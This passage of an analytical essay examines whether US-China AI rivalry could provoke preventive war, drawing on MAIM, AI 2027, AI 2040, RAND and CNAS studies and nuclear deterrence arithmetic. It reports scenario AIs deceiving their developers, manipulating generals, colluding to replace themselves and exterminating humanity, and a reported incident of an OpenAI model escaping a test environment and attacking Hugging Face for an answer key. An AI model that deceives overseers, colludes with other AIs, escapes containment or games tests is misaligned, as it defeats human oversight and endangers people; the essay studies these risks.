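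What a power gains by coming first also depends on the number of competitors. If the winner took everything, each of two equal powers could gain half of the world's power or lose the half it had, while each of five could gain four-fifths or lose one-fifth. With only two powers, each has less to gain and more to lose, so fear is a relatively stronger motive. A winner among five also may not keep its gains, because the four defeated powers could perhaps combine against it, whereas a single defeated rival would be on its own.

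### False alarms

Each additional state that watches an AI project and is willing to attack it adds another chance of a mistaken attack. Suppose a project is complying with an agreement, and each watching state has a 2% chance per year of wrongly concluding that it isn't and attacking.

With one watcher, the chance of a mistaken attack is 2% a year. With four independent watchers, as in a world of five powers, the chance that none of them attacks by mistake is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 92%, so the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 8%. Over ten years, the risk is about 18% with one watcher and 55% with four.

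The 2% figure is invented, and it would probably differ between the two worlds. A state with several fellow watchers might wait for one of them to act, and in Copeland's theory it would also fear the bystanders. If each of four watchers had only about a 0.5% chance of attacking by mistake, their combined risk would be about the same as the risk from one watcher at 2%. The calculation also assumes that the watchers make mistakes independently. If all four relied on the same faulty intelligence, they might make the same mistake, and the total risk would be closer to 2%. Sharing intelligence could also help them correct one another.

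More watchers are also more likely to catch a real violation. If each had a 50% chance of spotting a secret project, one watcher would miss half of them and four independent watchers would miss about 6%. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which any rival may sabotage a bid for AI dominance, extra enforcers would therefore make cheating riskier but also make mistaken attacks more likely. Allowing several states to inspect, but requiring their joint agreement for an attack, could keep much of the benefit of having more watchers.

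### Near-parity as a source of peace or of racing

The case for near-parity is that neither side can dictate terms, so both have a reason to negotiate. *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, from African Futures and Innovation, a forecasting programme at the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, puts the gap between the United States and China in AI at seven months and treats this as essentially parity. It calls parity a likely prerequisite for governing AI and cites nuclear weapons as the precedent. The only country to use them did so while it had a monopoly, and the two superpowers later built a system to limit their spread.

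The nuclear history supports only part of this argument. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was also behind when the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957 and when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968. The two governments held back because each could do the other terrible damage, which does not require equal arsenals. Two equally good AI models don't provide this kind of safety by themselves, because a model that matches a rival's today may be no defence against the one the rival has next year.

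A seven-month gap could also close or widen quickly, especially if one side automated its AI research first. Rendall and colleagues argue that at most one side can win a race to AGI and that trying to be first risks a race to the bottom on safety. A close contest probably increases that risk, because a developer has more to gain from skipping a month of testing if it is one month behind than if it is three years behind. But some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, which would reduce both the benefit of getting ahead and the fear of falling behind.

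Near-parity may therefore weaken the motive to attack but strengthen the motive to race. A government that is almost level has a good chance of catching up peacefully, and war would put that chance at risk. It also has the most to gain from speeding up. The danger of attack would return if one side began to pull away and the other saw its chance of catching up disappearing. An agreement to keep the gap small would have to limit the pace of both sides, because a small gap could widen within six months.

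### Russia and the middle powers

Whether the world has two great powers depends on what one counts. Motin (2024) counts three today, with Russia as the third. The Stimson Center describes an "unbalanced multipolarity" in which the United States and China lead but countries such as Japan, India, Germany and Turkey also matter. It cites an estimate that the American and communist blocs together produced 88% of world economic output in 1950 and that the same countries now produce 57%.

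A world with only two AI powers can still have several military powers. Russia, for example, could be one of Copeland's bystanders without a leading AI industry. It could profit from a war that exhausted the United States and China, because its nuclear arsenal and army would remain. That might make American and Chinese leaders hold back, even without a third competitor in AI. But if they expected superintelligence to make ordinary military power worthless, they would have little reason to worry about Russia.

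Russia might also sabotage an American or Chinese AI project itself if it feared that the project would make its nuclear deterrent useless. It could do so even if it had no hope of winning the AI race. A secret cyberattack would be especially dangerous if the victim blamed the wrong country. For example, a Russian attack on an American training run, routed through computers in China, could lead the United States to retaliate against China. If only the United States and China could carry out such attacks, the victim could identify the attacker by elimination, but this would not work if Russia could carry them out too.

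Countries other than the United States and China can also attack an AI project. Monteiro distinguishes states that could plausibly avoid defeat in an all-out defensive war against any other state from those that could not, and puts every nuclear-armed country, including France, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, in the first group. Such a state may be unable to compete in AI but still be hard to punish for an attack. Having no hope of catching up could even make it more willing to attack.

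Weaker states can also be drawn in. Monteiro explains that when there are two or more great powers, a dispute involving a small state tends to become a confrontation between its protector and the other side. AI adds places where this could happen, because an attack on a data centre or chip plant in an allied country would hit both that country and the bloc that uses it. The Stimson Center warns that building an American bloc against China could increase the risk of direct conflict.

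Countries outside the blocs might do more to calm a dispute. In Wayman's account, states on reasonable terms with both sides can host talks, arbitrate, or propose compromises that neither side could accept from its enemy. The United States and North Vietnam, for example, used Paris as neutral ground for talks in 1968. A middle power could host inspectors or examine evidence of an alleged violation, if neither AI power had forced it to choose a side.

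### How the three kinds of world compare

In the table, five states stand for a multipolar world, and the false-alarm figures come from the invented 2% example.

| Feature | One power | Two powers | Several powers | What two powers resemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other states can combine to offset the leader | No | Hardly | Yes | One power |
| A bystander of equal rank could profit from a war | No | No | Yes | One power |
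| Great powers can fight each other | No | Yes | Yes | Several powers |
| Someone can punish the strongest state for breaking a rule | No | Yes, its rival | Yes, a coalition | Several powers |
| A small state can find a protector against a great power | No | Yes | Yes | Several powers |
| Pairs of great powers that must verify each other | 0 | 1 | 10 | Neither |
| Yearly chance that an equal attacks a given project by mistake | None | 2% | About 8% | Neither |
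| Attention to rivals | No equal to watch | Fixed on one | Divided among four | Neither |

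## Forecast scenarios with an American and a Chinese bloc

No past rivalry between great powers was a contest for superintelligence, so forecasters have written scenarios that follow the two blocs step by step to a war, a treaty or one side's victory. A scenario can show that a path is coherent, with each event giving someone a plausible reason for the next, but not how likely that path is. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true (0.8¹⁰). Several of the main scenarios also share authors or build on earlier ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the writers had worked separately.

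### The call for an American lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. It forecast AGI by about 2027, followed by an intelligence explosion that could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He expected the US government to be running the leading project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over a country with nuclear weapons.

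The essays are now mainly of historical interest, but later scenarios adopted or disputed their view of the two blocs. Aschenbrenner considered a narrow lead especially dangerous because neither side could risk stopping to fix safety problems. With a comfortable lead, he thought, the United States could pause when it needed to. Once it was plainly winning, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for China giving up the race. The offer was meant partly to prevent a last Chinese attempt to sabotage the American project.

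Fearon's commitment problem makes such a promise hard to believe, because the United States would be making the promise just as it gained the power to break it. The plan also needs a lead that China cannot steal. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which also calls for a national project, concludes that China has probably penetrated the American AI labs. It adds that Chinese factories make key data-centre components, that Beijing could use many of these for spying or sabotage, and that moving their production to the United States would take years.

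### A theft and a narrowing gap

The best-known two-bloc scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the story one period at a time, then discarded that draft and started again. At publication they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than in the story. They gave no probability for either of its two endings.

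The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and DeepCent is six months behind. The Chinese government begins merging the country's AI research under DeepCent and builds a huge data centre at a nuclear power plant. Some officials suggest blockading or invading Taiwan, but the government relies on espionage instead.

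In February 2027 Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. They use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy about 4% of the model from each, in under two hours. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

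By August DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, down from six in mid-2026, but China has fallen further behind in what its AI can do. OpenBrain's AI speeds up its algorithmic research tenfold in June and 25-fold by August, so the two-month gap represents between 20 and 50 months of progress at the old human pace. The six-month gap represented about nine at most. A government that tracked only the number of months would wrongly conclude that China was catching up.

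In this scenario, both governments now consider using force. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres. Hawks in Beijing want action against Taiwan, whose factories make more than 80% of American AI chips. China also sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty but makes no progress.

### Two endings without a war

In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is deceiving them and pursuing its own goals. A committee of company leaders and officials must vote on whether to keep using it while DeepCent is two months behind, and the story splits at this vote.

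In the *AI 2027* race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. By November China is three months behind, and its leader offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, partly out of fear that American AI could bring down the Chinese government. The US president refuses because the United States is winning. During 2028 each country's AI persuades its generals that the other side is building terrible new weapons, and both countries arm rapidly. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace deal under which a system they design together, Consensus-1, replaces them both. The humans celebrate, but the deal serves only the AIs, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

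The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* starts with a 6–4 vote to slow down instead. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and loses its lead. To protect the project, the president forces five trailing American companies to give up their own projects and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share.

This alarms China, which wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate. Inspectors could check that chips were switched off, or tamper-resistant devices could report what the chips were doing. But neither government is convinced that these methods would detect cheating, and neither wants to be seen giving in, so they don't reach an agreement.

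By February 2028, American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%, and China is vaguely threatening war, possibly nuclear war. The president decides to race for victory, reasoning that China may not fight and that a deal could probably stop a war before it went nuclear. Delaney thinks the United States would more likely back down, but only after severe hostile action. In this scenario, China has so far only made threats.

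The settlement comes in July 2028, when DeepCent's AI secretly offers to betray China in exchange for resources in space. OpenBrain's AI, which unlike DeepCent's follows its instructions, reports the offer to the White House. China hears only about a decoy treaty. Both countries replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, which enforces the secret bargain. Around 2030 a bloodless coup overthrows the Chinese government, and China joins a world government under obvious American control.

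Consensus-1 is meant to solve the commitment problem. Each country gradually replaces its chips with new ones that run it, in step with the other. If one side reneged when 30% of its chips were new, it would have to fight the AI on those chips as well as its rival. This would make a promise enforceable without trust, but it requires making a superintelligence obey a treaty, and nobody knows how to do that today. A peaceful ending that depends on such a method doesn't show what governments could agree on before the method exists.

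*AI 2027* concludes that an international race will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". Both of its endings include a deal, although China has a strong motive to attack in each. In the race ending, China fears for its government and its offer of concessions has been refused, but the story moves into 2028 without much explanation of why it doesn't attack. The threat of nuclear retaliation may deter it, or it may still hope to catch up. In the slowdown ending, China's leaders make a deal that they believe is a compromise but that turns out to be surrender. A Chinese government that suspected this outcome would have a much stronger reason to fight in 2028.

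*AI 2027 Response* calls the cooperation between the two AIs in the race ending implausible, because one is much more powerful than the other and negotiation would be difficult. It also objects that the scenario overlooks other large American companies, whose political influence would make nationalisation harder.

### How the forecast has fared

The dates in *AI 2027* now look too early. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, an AI surpasses human AI researchers by August 2027, 28 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take about 43 months, until November 2028.

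That rough calculation comes close to Kokotajlo's current view. In a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he puts his median for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier. Events are behind the schedule in *AI 2027*, but the group still expects the scenario's central event within a few years.

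Some of the scenario's technical predictions have been fairly accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits it with foreseeing the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026, though the blog's owner, Scott Alexander, co-wrote the scenario. In the story, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to survive by hacking into other servers and copying itself there. By July 2026, a real OpenAI model had shown related hacking skills when it broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key.

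The political predictions have held up less well. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, but in reality several companies have been vying for the lead. The group acknowledged this in January 2026 with a new variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two American rivals trail OpenBrain by only a month. China was supposed to begin nationalising its AI research in mid-2026, but it has not publicly done so. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley.

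Relations between the governments have also been less hostile than in the scenario. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. The scenario's most dangerous events, starting with the theft of February 2027, are still in the future, so only its account of the lead-up to a crisis can be tested yet, not its account of how governments behave in one.

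Publishing the scenario may have changed what happens. US Vice President Vance has read it, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. A leader who takes the story seriously might seek a treaty sooner, or share the fear that leads its fictional governments to plan attacks. In China, much of the coverage in the first few days left out DeepCent and the race.

### When the side that is behind would strike

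Some analysts ask what follows if AI automates its own development, without setting dates or inventing companies. They assume that the country with the best AI will then improve it fastest, so its lead keeps growing. In their model, the superpowers run heavily state-backed projects, and without an agreement the race has three possible outcomes: one country gains a decisive strategic advantage, humans lose control of the AI, or a country that is behind starts a war.

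The outcome depends largely on whether the trailing country recognises the threat in time. If progress is predictable, or if the leader's research is easy to observe, the trailing country will at some point realise that waiting means total defeat. It is then likely to attack the leader's research programme, and a very destructive war follows. If it realises too late, the leader continues until it either dominates the world or loses control of its AI. The model gives no probabilities for the three outcomes.

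In Debs and Monteiro's model, by contrast, the threat of attack deters any investment that the rival can see. The three-outcome model leads to war by assuming that the leader continues despite the threat. That is plausible if the leader doubts the threat or thinks that stopping would hand victory to its rival. But if the leader believes the threat and can verify that its rival has stopped too, the visibility of their investments could lead both sides to pause.

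In this model, middle powers cannot compete with the superpowers and can do little alone to stop them. A country can ally itself with one bloc, but this works only if its patron wins, keeps control of its AI and avoids a great war. Even then, the ally would have no protection if the patron turned on it.

A different approach starts from the rules that governments might adopt. Researchers who favour a halt to dangerous AI development distinguish four regimes:

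- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the technical and legal means to restrict AI, then use them for an internationally coordinated stop.
- **US National Project.** Washington races to build advanced AI and seeks sole control over its development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch.** Governments intervene about as little as they do today.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** Countries slow one another down through sabotage and deterrence, much as in MAIM.

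The regimes are better understood as stages a rivalry might pass through than as separate forecasts, because one could turn into another. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, for example, a light-touch world becomes something like an American national project, and China's fear of it creates a threat of war.

CNAS does divide the rivalry into stages. Its report, published in August 2026, does not predict when AGI will arrive. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and uses what it calls "informed speculation", based on the history of American and Chinese competition, to examine four phases:

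1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
2. One country is about to achieve it.
3. One country has it and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

The theories of preventive war suggest that the danger of war would change as the two countries develop AGI. While both are still pursuing it, neither can be sure which will get there first, so each has a reason to wait. When one is about to succeed, the other has its last chance to stop it. Once one country has AGI, it may attack to keep its monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider the more likely cause of war. When both have AGI, the danger should fall, unless another large shift in power is coming.

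CNAS itself warns that the phases could blur together if AGI does not arrive as a distinct, observable event. No one could then be sure that the last chance to attack had come. That uncertainty might prevent a deliberate strike, but it could also lead a nervous government to act on a false alarm.

Most scenarios cast China as the country tempted to attack, but CNAS also considers that the United States might be tempted. It recommends that the U.S. government rehearse deciding when and how to block a Chinese AGI project, and that it prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops AGI first. CNAS says the race could increase the risk of military conflict but does not estimate the probability of war.

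CNAS also disagrees with the three-outcome model about how much AGI would matter. A country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, for instance through faster growth or new weapons, and sometimes it would fail. The longer this takes, the more time its rival has to respond without going to war.

### From forecast to proposed treaty

In July 2026 the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a course of action instead of predicting one. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under their agreement, called Plan A, both countries forbid the rapid intelligence explosion that drives *AI 2027*. Companies publish their research but not their model weights, and slower developers catch up. Companies in several countries would then advance slowly instead of racing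 in secret, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Plan A is meant to keep the peace by making the treaty's collapse less dangerous. The world's computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so a race that resumed later would be faster than the one the treaty had stopped. To prevent this, each country would be able to destroy the computing power its rival had built since the deal. The United States might put new data centres in Mongolia and China might put its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed. Kill switches controlled by the rival are another option.

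The authors put the chance that Plan A or something like it will happen at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Lawfare reports that he has since changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. These are judgements about political will and can't be derived from the scenario itself.

The AI Futures Project puts a secret project's chance of winning under Plan A at less than 10% and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader of its blog objected that China could gain even from a secret project that failed, because the agreement would still have slowed the United States. The objection has some force, but China would also be slowing its own main projects. If the United States discovered the secret one, the deal could collapse and China could lose its new data centres.

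The two governments may also fail to agree on terms. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, and that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. In Fearon's terms, there may be a bargain that both sides prefer to war, but the United States has little reason to accept it unless it thinks war, or losing control of its AI, is a serious possibility.

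One alternative to Plan A, described in the podcast episode *AI 2040 Plan B*, is an American campaign to slow China down by sabotaging its data centres and chip factories, which could escalate to military strikes. In this scenario, the country that is ahead attacks first. The sabotage would also damage the diplomatic relations that Plan A needs, so a government that tried it first might be unable to negotiate a treaty later.

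### The assumptions that lead to war or a treaty

The scenarios differ more in the conditions under which governments make decisions than in what those governments want. In the table, "visible" and "hidden" refer to whether the trailing country in the three-outcome model can see the leader's progress.

| Scenario | Speed | What the rival can see | Lead | State control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
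| *Situational Awareness* | Very fast | Much, through espionage | Comfortable, if secrets are safe | American government project | American offer to China |
| *AI 2027*, race | Very fast | Much, until China loses its last spy | Two to three months | Full in China, partial in the US | Sham deal, then human extinction |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Very fast | Enough to fear defeat | None at first, then growing | Strong in both | Deal that China doesn't understand |
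| Three-outcome model, visible | Very fast | Nearly everything | Growing | Strong in both | War |
| Three-outcome model, hidden | Very fast | Little | Growing | Strong in both | Dominance or loss of control |
| *AI 2040* | Slowed by agreement | Nearly all research | Small | Each state regulates its own companies | Treaty |

Speed matters most, because every scenario that brings the two powers close to war includes an intelligence explosion. When power shifts gradually, the leader can compensate its rival at each step, as in the bargaining models. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of five scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations published in July 2025, includes a plateau in which a shortage of data limits progress and models still fail at basic reasoning in 2026. Such a plateau would have removed much of the reason for a preventive attack, but it has not happened. A later plateau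 is still possible, though even weaker AI could disrupt the military balance.

If the United States and China can see each other's AI projects, the result can be war or a treaty. Each country would need this visibility to check that the other had stopped its projects, but could also use it to decide when to attack a rival that was pulling ahead. The result depends on whether the leading country is willing to slow down. In the three-outcome model it is unwilling, so visibility leads to war, whereas in *AI 2040* both countries have already agreed to slow down, so visibility reassures them. Without such an agreement, publishing research could be dangerous if it showed the trailing country that it was about to lose, although it would also help that country catch up.

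The size of the lead affects who wants a treaty. In *AI 2027*, China asks for one when it is behind, and the United States refuses because it is ahead. Aschenbrenner hoped that a comfortable lead would make the United States generous, but *AI 2027* suggests that a leader may see little reason to compromise. The two countries could agree more easily if they were level, or if both feared their own AI more than they feared each other. In the scenario's race ending, China's leader fears Chinese AI, but the US president believes that American AI is under control.

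State control of AI projects makes it easier both to sign a treaty and to start a war. A government that runs the projects can stop them without first having to persuade or compel companies. But merging the companies creates a larger threat and a more obvious target. In the slowdown ending, China begins to consider war after Washington has combined American companies' computing power. In a report on eight possible long-run outcomes of AGI, RAND also treats centralisation as a key variable and examines how it could help or harm the United States.

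Nearly all of these stories assume that the trailing country is racing and cannot accept losing. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats China's intentions as an open question, along with how fast AI advances and how easily others can copy it. It argues that even partial Chinese investment raises the odds that China follows closely or unexpectedly catches up. A country that expects to copy its rival's systems within months has much less reason to risk a war over them.

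RAND questions whether coming first would be decisive. If accidents and disruption badly harm early adopters of advanced AI, a country that adopts it later but manages the risks better could overtake them. A Chinese or American government that believed this would not expect to lose everything by losing the first race, so it would have a reason to wait, even in the fast, visible race that leads to war in the three-outcome model.

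## Would a lead in AI provoke an attack?

The scenarios that end in war assume that advanced AI will bring overwhelming power and that the trailing government will foresee this. Analysts who have examined these assumptions disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM, at the high extreme and a 2025 work by Zachary Burdette of RAND and several co-authors at the low extreme.

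### What a government would weigh

RAND also published the study by Burdette and Demelash as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The key variables in its framework, which Clark quotes, are:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

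The expected shift in power is most dangerous if it is large, fast and lasting. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind has time to catch up. Clark contrasts this with AI that improves itself so quickly that the military balance changes before anyone can respond.

How well an attack works depends on its target and method. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection, lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies and the AI models themselves as possible targets. An attacker could also threaten or kill researchers, or frighten investors. The methods range from missile strikes to sabotage so subtle that the victim might not notice it. Some methods would be much easier than the strikes on hundreds of sites that Mazarr considers impossible without nuclear weapons, but they would probably cause shorter delays.

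The downside for the attacker varies just as much. A missile strike on a nuclear power risks a general war, while a cyberattack might have very little downside. Mueller points out that a government has little reason not to try an attack with little downside, even if the chance of success is tiny. So even if war is unlikely, sabotage could be much more likely.

The last variable is whether leaders expect a stronger rival to start a war or make excessive demands that they could no longer refuse. A government that thinks a war over Taiwan is coming anyway has more reason to attack early than one that expects to live with its rival on tolerable terms.

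According to a passage Clark quotes from the study, leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they believed both that a rival's AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and that force could prevent this without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway.

A calculation with invented figures shows how demanding this combination is. Suppose a government estimates a 30% chance of national catastrophe if it waits, and considers a general war equally catastrophic. An attack has a 50% chance of removing the danger and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the attack also has a probability w of starting a general war, the total risk of catastrophe after attacking is w + (1 − w) × 0.5 × 0.3, which is below 30% only if w is less than about 18%.

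| Feared chance of catastrophe from waiting | Chance that an attack removes the danger | Highest risk of general war worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 3% |
| 30% | 20% | 8% |
| 30% | 50% | 18% |
| 60% | 50% | 43% |

A government that sees only a 5% danger would have to be almost sure that its attack would not escalate. A missile strike on the United States or China probably could not meet that condition, though a deniable cyberattack might. A government that sees a 60% danger would accept a risk of nuclear war that would seem reckless to anyone who doesn't share its fear. The calculation also assumes that the government must choose now. If it could wait a year, learn more and still attack, waiting would look better in every row of the table.

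### Preventing a monopoly or keeping one

Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely, but that a country would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. Their variables suggest several reasons why the country with AGI might be more willing to attack, even though the country without it has more to fear.

Before anyone has AGI, leaders considering a preventive attack would have to risk war over a forecast of its military value. A country that already has AGI has seen what it can do and has a better idea of what it would lose if a rival caught up. It may also have better means of attack. If AGI is very good at finding flaws in software, for example, the country might be able to disrupt a rival's project without firing a missile. It might also expect its AGI capabilities to limit the rival's retaliation.

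The trailing country has alternatives to war that the leader lacks, such as copying its rival's technology. Mueller suggests that China might let the United States reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and then try to put the technology to better use. A preventive attack would undermine this strategy by damaging the research that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could effectively control an AGI built by a private company.

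There are also reasons to doubt the finding. A monopolist could extend its lead instead of attacking, and parity with a rival is usually less frightening than domination by it. In the calculation above, a monopolist that saw a 10% chance of catastrophe from losing its monopoly, and had an 80% chance of stopping its rival, would accept about an 8% risk of general war. A trailing country that saw a 30% chance of catastrophe, and had a 20% chance of success, would accept about the same risk. The monopolist would be more likely to attack than the trailing country only if it also thought that war was less likely to follow or would do it less harm.

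If the finding is right, a United States that reaches AGI first may have a stronger motive to attack than China does. American analysts have also considered a US attack in the opposite situation. The CNAS report of August 2026 says that if China seemed close to AGI, Washington should consider extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres before the system was finished.

A November 2025 RAND newsletter featured a related article with a similar message in its title, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Burdette and Mueller both worked on it, so it adds little independent support for the study's low estimate.

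### From AI to national power

An attack makes sense only if the rival's AI would otherwise shift power a great deal. Mueller sorts the abilities that enthusiasts expect from AGI into four groups: military and cyber weapons that other states could not defend against, defences that would stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. These would arrive in different ways and at different speeds. A cyber weapon might be ready as soon as the AI was, whereas a missile shield would take years to build.

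In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) use different categories, which they discussed with senior national security leaders. They consider how AI affects deterrence and the projection of force, the resources behind national power, and a state's ability to understand and adapt to its surroundings. The last is easy to overlook, but a government with excellent AI and poor judgement might learn less from its AI than a rival with slightly worse AI and better institutions.

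James Fearon, whose 1995 paper supplied the bargaining model, argues in the Perry World House and RAND collection that turning ideas into power would be slow. If an AGI designed a brilliant swarm of military drones, someone would still have to build the factories, organise production and make thousands of small decisions, often with people who had different aims. The armed forces would then have to learn to use the drones. Fearon suspects that the greatest military advantage would go to the country that used AGI to make its defence industry far more efficient, an improvement that depends on politics and organisation as much as on the AI.

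Mueller assumes that AGI would take more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces, and CNAS expects some attempts to turn AGI into wealth or influence to fail. If they are right, the trailing country would have time to respond after its rival reached AGI, and the case for attacking beforehand would be much weaker.

Automation could shorten this delay. If AI ran the factories, designed the machines and managed the suppliers, turning an idea into a weapon would require fewer human decisions. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. The first useful weapons might still come years after the first AGI, but the rival would probably have much less time than past great powers had.

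Fearon's more important argument is that even enormous wealth would not let a country conquer a nuclear power. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with either country's, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. The United States has a much larger arsenal and still has not been able to force North Korea to stop developing nuclear weapons. By this reasoning, if AGI made the American economy ten times larger, China would be poorer by comparison but no easier to invade.

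Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. That should reassure a trailing country about its survival, which it can credibly threaten nuclear war to defend. It is less reassuring about a distant ally or a disputed island, where the same threat may not be credible.

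Fearon accepts that AI could make a real difference in such limited conflicts. Drones helped Azerbaijan retake Nagorno-Karabakh, and an early user of AGI might seize territory in a similar way. But he expects AI to favour defenders on the whole, since attacking troops have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them. AI might also make both sides less confident of any complicated operation, because neither could rule out that the other had already hacked its computers.

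### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Fearon's argument depends on nuclear retaliation remaining possible. Rendall and colleagues mention that AI might prevent it by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by making missile defences able to stop every warhead. A cyberattack on the networks through which leaders order a launch might also prevent it. If any of these worked, the country with the better AI could threaten its rival without fearing nuclear retaliation.

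In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Fearon argues that to destroy a nuclear arsenal, an attacker would have to find submarines, truck-mounted launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores, and hit them all at nearly the same time. Better analysis would not be enough, because thousands of sensors, missiles and people would also have to perform as planned in an operation no one could fully test beforehand. The defender could make the attack harder by using decoys or moving its forces at random. One political scientist suggested to Fearon that if missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the nuclear powers could put them in large lakes, such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

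Simple arithmetic supports Fearon here. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons in separate places and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker has about a 37% chance of destroying them all (0.99¹⁰⁰), and on average one survives. If the attacker has overestimated its abilities and the true figure is 90%, ten survive on average. Without a realistic test, the attacker would have trouble telling 99% from 90%.

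An imperfect first strike and an imperfect missile defence could be much more dangerous together than either would be alone. If the attacker could destroy 99% of the weapons and intercept nine-tenths of the survivors, each weapon would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching its target, and the chance that none got through would be about 90%. A one-in-ten chance of losing a city would still deter most governments, though perhaps not one that thought it was about to be destroyed. These figures assume that each weapon's fate is independent, but one flaw in the defender's communications could disable many weapons at once, and a flaw in the attacker's software could leave many intact.

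Fearon thinks a missile shield would be even harder to build than a disarming strike would be to carry out. Hypersonic missiles and weapons in partial orbit can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm the sensors. A country that feared a perfect shield could also bypass it by smuggling small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory, much as criminals smuggle drugs and Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently partly out of worry about American missile defences.

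To protect nuclear command systems from cyberattacks, Fearon recommends separating them more strictly from outside networks and using paper codes that only the sender and receiver have. Even a successful cyberattack might disable these systems only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the government. He admits that he has no good answer if an AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the systems, though the victim might then have bigger problems than its nuclear weapons.

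Other analysts share much of his scepticism. Patell and Guest cite Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, among others, who argue that a decisive advantage would require many demanding technical conditions to hold. AI might also help the defender. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI for deception and cyber resilience, both of which would also help a nuclear force survive.

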